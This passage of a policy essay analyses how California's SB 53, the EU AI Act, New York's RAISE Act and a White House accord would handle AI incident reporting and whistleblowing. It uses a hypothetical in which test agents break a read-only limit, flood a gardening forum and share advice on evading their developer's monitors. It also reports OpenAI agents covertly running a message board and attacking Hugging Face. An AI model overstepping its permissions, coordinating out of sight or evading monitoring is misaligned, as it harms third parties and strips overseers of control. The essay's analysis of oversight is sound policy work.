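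Anthropic also reworded the research threshold in July, a week before the date the August report applies to. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a bad result, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company revises its own test. But Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice. It could remove most of the doubt by giving results under both the old and new wording in its next report.

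### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind also has internal reviewers but publishes much less about their views. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council will review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. In September 2025 the company extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

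These councils may be at least as strict as Anthropic's reviewers. But the framework doesn't require Google DeepMind to publish the councils' objections, so an outsider can learn which council approved a plan but not whether any of its members disagreed.

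## Laws and agreements that require internal reporting

Anthropic wrote the policy behind its risk reports and rewrote it in February and July 2026, but developers can't rewrite laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to show those reports to the company's directors. The European Union and New York have related laws, and six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

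A hypothetical incident illustrates how far these rules reach. An AI developer called Larkfield is testing agents on a web search task in which they may read websites but not write to them. The agents find a way to post thousands of messages on a Danish gardening forum. The messages contain answers to their tasks and advice on avoiding Larkfield's monitors. A Larkfield engineer notices on 1 June, three weeks after the posts began, and shuts the agents down. Nobody is hurt, but the forum's owner spends a weekend deleting posts. In a real incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents did much the same to a German wiki.

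### What California requires developers to find out

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The act covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In this example, Larkfield is a large developer.

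SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

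A developer's duty to find things out is therefore about as strong as its own promises. If Larkfield's staff don't review the agents' network traffic every week, Larkfield has broken the law if its framework says they will, but not if it says they "may consider" doing so. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases like "may consider" for important steps.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This rule covers models that the public never sees, and most of OpenAI's trouble in 2026 began with such models. But SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so Larkfield could argue that a model under test is not yet in use. The summary would mention the forum only if Larkfield's staff thought the incident affected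 a catastrophic risk.

### Does the forum count as an incident?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
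- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the rule on deception could cover the forum, because nobody was hurt. Larkfield's agents shared advice on avoiding its monitors, and a web search task is not designed to make a model deceive anybody. But Larkfield would also have to conclude that messages on a gardening forum demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Its lawyers would probably say the messages don't, and few people outside the company would know enough to dispute this.

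California took a similar view of a worse event, the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Cluttering a forum is less serious than breaking into another company's systems, so it won't meet the threshold either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier, tougher bill and signing this narrower one.

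Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, drew the same conclusion about the German wiki. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". The laws' definitions support him, though someone could argue that when agents organise themselves and hide from monitors, this is an early form of evading control. A reporting duty does little if it applies only when that argument succeeds.

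The forum's owner could report the incident herself, since the state's reporting system is open to the public. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

Even when an event clearly qualifies, the start of the 15 days is uncertain because SB 53 doesn't say whose discovery counts. If Larkfield's engineer understands the problem on 1 June and the head of security hears about it on 1 July, the deadline would be 16 June under the collective knowledge doctrine. If only a senior person's knowledge counts, the deadline would be 16 July, so Larkfield's poor internal communication would give it an extra month to report.

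### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large developer to provide a reasonable internal process for employees to report concerns anonymously. This is the part of the act most likely to get word of the forum to Larkfield's directors, and it doesn't depend on the definition of an incident. The employee must believe in good faith that the information points to a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or to a violation of the act.

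Good faith is an easy standard to meet. A safety researcher at Larkfield who honestly thinks the forum is a sign of something dangerous could use the channel, even if the company's lawyers disagree. The developer must then update the researcher every month on its investigation and what it has done in response.

At least once a quarter, the developer must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The act refers to the disclosures themselves, not a summary, so the board should see the employee's own words. OpenAI's directors had no such right in 2022, when they relied on Sam Altman to tell them what the safety board had approved.

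Under quarterly reporting, though, a report filed just after one board meeting might not reach the directors for three months. OpenAI's staff apparently found the German wiki less than three weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The duty also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Larkfield's safety researchers qualify, but the engineer who found the forum may not, and a product manager who noticed odd complaints would not. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late changes to the bill narrowed this definition and excluded most people who work for AI companies. A sensible developer would open the channel to everyone, because warnings often come from people who don't work on safety.

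### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53's protection against retaliation covers the same narrow group. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim, which is a higher standard than good faith.

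An employee who sues must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating temporarily, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider the "chilling effect" on other employees. Lawmakers were right to include this requirement, since Morrison and Milliken found that staff learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to colleagues.

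The act's protection is slightly broader than San Francisco Public Press suggests. The outlet describes it as limited to four types of incident, three of which require that somebody has already been injured or killed. The list of incidents helps determine which employees qualify, but those who qualify may also report a danger before any incident, or that the developer has broken a commitment in its framework.

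The list of protected recipients excludes journalists and outside researchers. An employee who takes a concern to METR therefore gets no protection from this part of the act, even if the developer has invited METR to investigate. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees outside the protected group who report suspected lawbreaking. Keeping quiet about the forum was probably legal, in which case that law would help Larkfield's engineer very little.

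### Penalties and the first lawsuit

The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For the smallest company that counts as large under the law, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If Larkfield expects a reported incident to cost it $5 million in lost sales, the fine alone gives it no reason to report, even if the state is certain to find out.

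In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. Enforcement depends on news stories, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The public won't learn much from the reports because they are exempt from public records requests, although from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

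California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

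No court has tested these allegations yet, but they show that a state can pursue a developer over an event that the state's incident rule didn't cover. The event was already public by then, so the state learned about it too late to prevent anything.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed the act before its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A developer under investigation has an obvious reason to look cooperative, but lawmakers can act on the request whatever the motive.

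### Europe's rules on incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A company that never looked for incidents would have trouble showing that it kept track of them, so the EU's law is stricter than California's about what a developer must find out.

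A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds detail. It sets the deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company
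- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

Larkfield's forum incident doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. The forum's owner lost a weekend, which is not serious harm to property, and a gardening forum is not critical infrastructure. If the agents tampered with the site's software, someone could call that a cyberattack, and Larkfield would then have five days to report it. OpenAI and an outside expert disagreed on this point after the wiki incident.

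The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If Larkfield's agents ran on an unreleased model, the company could claim this exemption. The Commission could reply that agents posting on a stranger's website were operating in real-world conditions, but the act mainly uses that term for planned trials, not escapes. If the agents ran on a model that Larkfield already sells, its claim to the exemption would be much weaker.

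OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki anyway. Developers may therefore report doubtful cases to be safe, particularly when the fines are large. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at several levels within the company. Some managers are responsible for the risks, others support and monitor that work, and a board committee or similar body oversees it. Someone such as the head of internal audit must check that the arrangements work. On 27 June, nobody outside OpenAI could tell who had the authority to stop the test, so naming the responsible people in advance is worthwhile. But a named risk officer would have learned of the forum only if the engineer's report reached them.

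The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that its model is similar to one already judged safe, or can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators test models and wouldn't necessarily see an incident log.

### New York's late amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

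The original bill might have applied to Larkfield's forum. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the bill covered incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting on its own without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author said these incidents could include events that hadn't yet led to harm.

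Amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with that of California's SB 53. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final act shares some key definitions with SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines.

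New York therefore kept a faster deadline but dropped wording that would have applied it to more events. This is a poor trade for Larkfield, because a 72-hour deadline makes no difference if nobody has to report the event. The new office might be able to fix some of this through its rules. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

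### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

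On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, reporting on the White House announcement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for setting minimum standards for internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that board reviews also have a January deadline.

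None of these deadlines is for reporting an incident. If Larkfield had signed, its safety team might hear about the forum and an auditor might find it in the records, but both would depend on how Larkfield set up the work. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they will have few agreed standards to measure the companies against.

An accord like this could still do more than an incident rule to reduce a company's ignorance of its own systems, because it puts people inside the company whose job is to investigate. But each company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace one it dislikes, so a paid auditor will feel at least as much pressure as METR's researchers did at OpenAI.

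The rules differ most in how quickly they would bring an incident like Larkfield's to somebody outside the company, if it qualified:

| Rule | Deadline after discovery on 1 June | Would the forum qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, once in force | 4 June | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | 6 June, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the agents' tampering amounts to a cyberattack and the testing exemption doesn't apply |
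| California's SB 53 | 16 June | Probably not |
| White House accord | No announced deadline | Not applicable |

### Companies' own whistleblowing policies

Many of the people who might notice Larkfield's forum would have to rely on the company's own policy. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published five developers' answers to a survey about such policies. OpenAI had a public policy. Google DeepMind had internal policies and pointed to Google's public code of conduct. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but had not published them. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

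Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies explicitly covered misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI's policy listed pressure to suppress safety concerns but not misleading communications, and xAI's listed only violations of the law. Larkfield's engineer would have nothing that qualified for reporting under a policy as narrow as xAI's.

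OpenAI said it set no specific timelines for acknowledging a report, giving updates or reaching a decision. It also said it fully protected disclosures outside the company. The question covered disclosures to government agencies, journalists and civil society groups, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The companies described their own policies, which can look better in a survey than they do to someone thinking of using them.

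OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on reporting possible violations in January. Employees can use an anonymous line at any hour, and the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle the reports. "Certain issues" may also go to the board's audit committee, but SB 53 requires the company to share concerns covered by the law with directors every quarter. The policy forbids retaliation but bars employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

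### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that never searches its logs will discover few. Suppose Larkfield is deciding whether to search a year of test transcripts. It estimates a 10 percent chance of finding a reportable incident, which would cost it $5 million in lost business. The search therefore has an expected cost of $500,000 plus the computing bill, and Larkfield can avoid both by not searching. Former researchers at Meta described lawyers who reasoned in much the same way about data on children.

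Anthropic, by contrast, searched its test transcripts for incidents in 2026 and published what it found, even though SB 53 was already in force. But those incidents may well have fallen below the reporting threshold, and OpenAI's trouble had made searching look wise. So this case doesn't show how a developer would behave if it expected to find something with serious legal consequences.

Legislators could deal with this by requiring developers to search for incidents, for example by reviewing a random sample of test transcripts every month. They could also count the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident. American aviation has a gentler method, in which pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI would suit incidents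 like Larkfield's, where outsiders need the information more than they need to punish anybody.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more reports, perhaps too many. OpenAI was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. Ten reviewers at a state office, each reading five reports a day, would need 400 working days to read 20,000 reports. Developers could instead report new kinds of misbehaviour within days and send a table of counts for familiar kinds each quarter.

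In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and the government checking their claims. They call it a "critical first step" and say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people behind the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they are close to the organisations it concerns. Their defence is reasonable, but an act meant to produce evidence should not leave out the most informative event of its first year.

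Reporting duties can also produce documents that nobody learns from. A director who receives 300 pages of disclosures each quarter may read only the covering note.

Evaluators who work inside the company could help with this. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included evaluators inside laboratories in the legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A resident evaluator at Larkfield could read the security alerts every morning and talk to the engineer about the forum before any lawyer decided whether it was a critical safety incident. At OpenAI, a resident evaluator, who would have had no launch date to meet, could have read the responders' findings on 27 June and told somebody senior that day.

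Residents would spend their days with the people they watch and might come to share their view of what is normal, as NASA's safety staff could. Developers' staff might stop writing things down if they expected a resident to read them. Developers would also worry about trade secrets, and few people have the skills for the job without already working for a developer or hoping to.

Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce the first problem. A public agency should pay them so that their jobs don't depend on the company. New York's act already provides for charges on large developers to fund its oversight office, and a similar charge could fund the residents' pay. The residents would need access to the incident log and the right to contact the regulator without the company's permission. Without that right, a resident who found the forum could report it only to the managers the engineer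 could have told.
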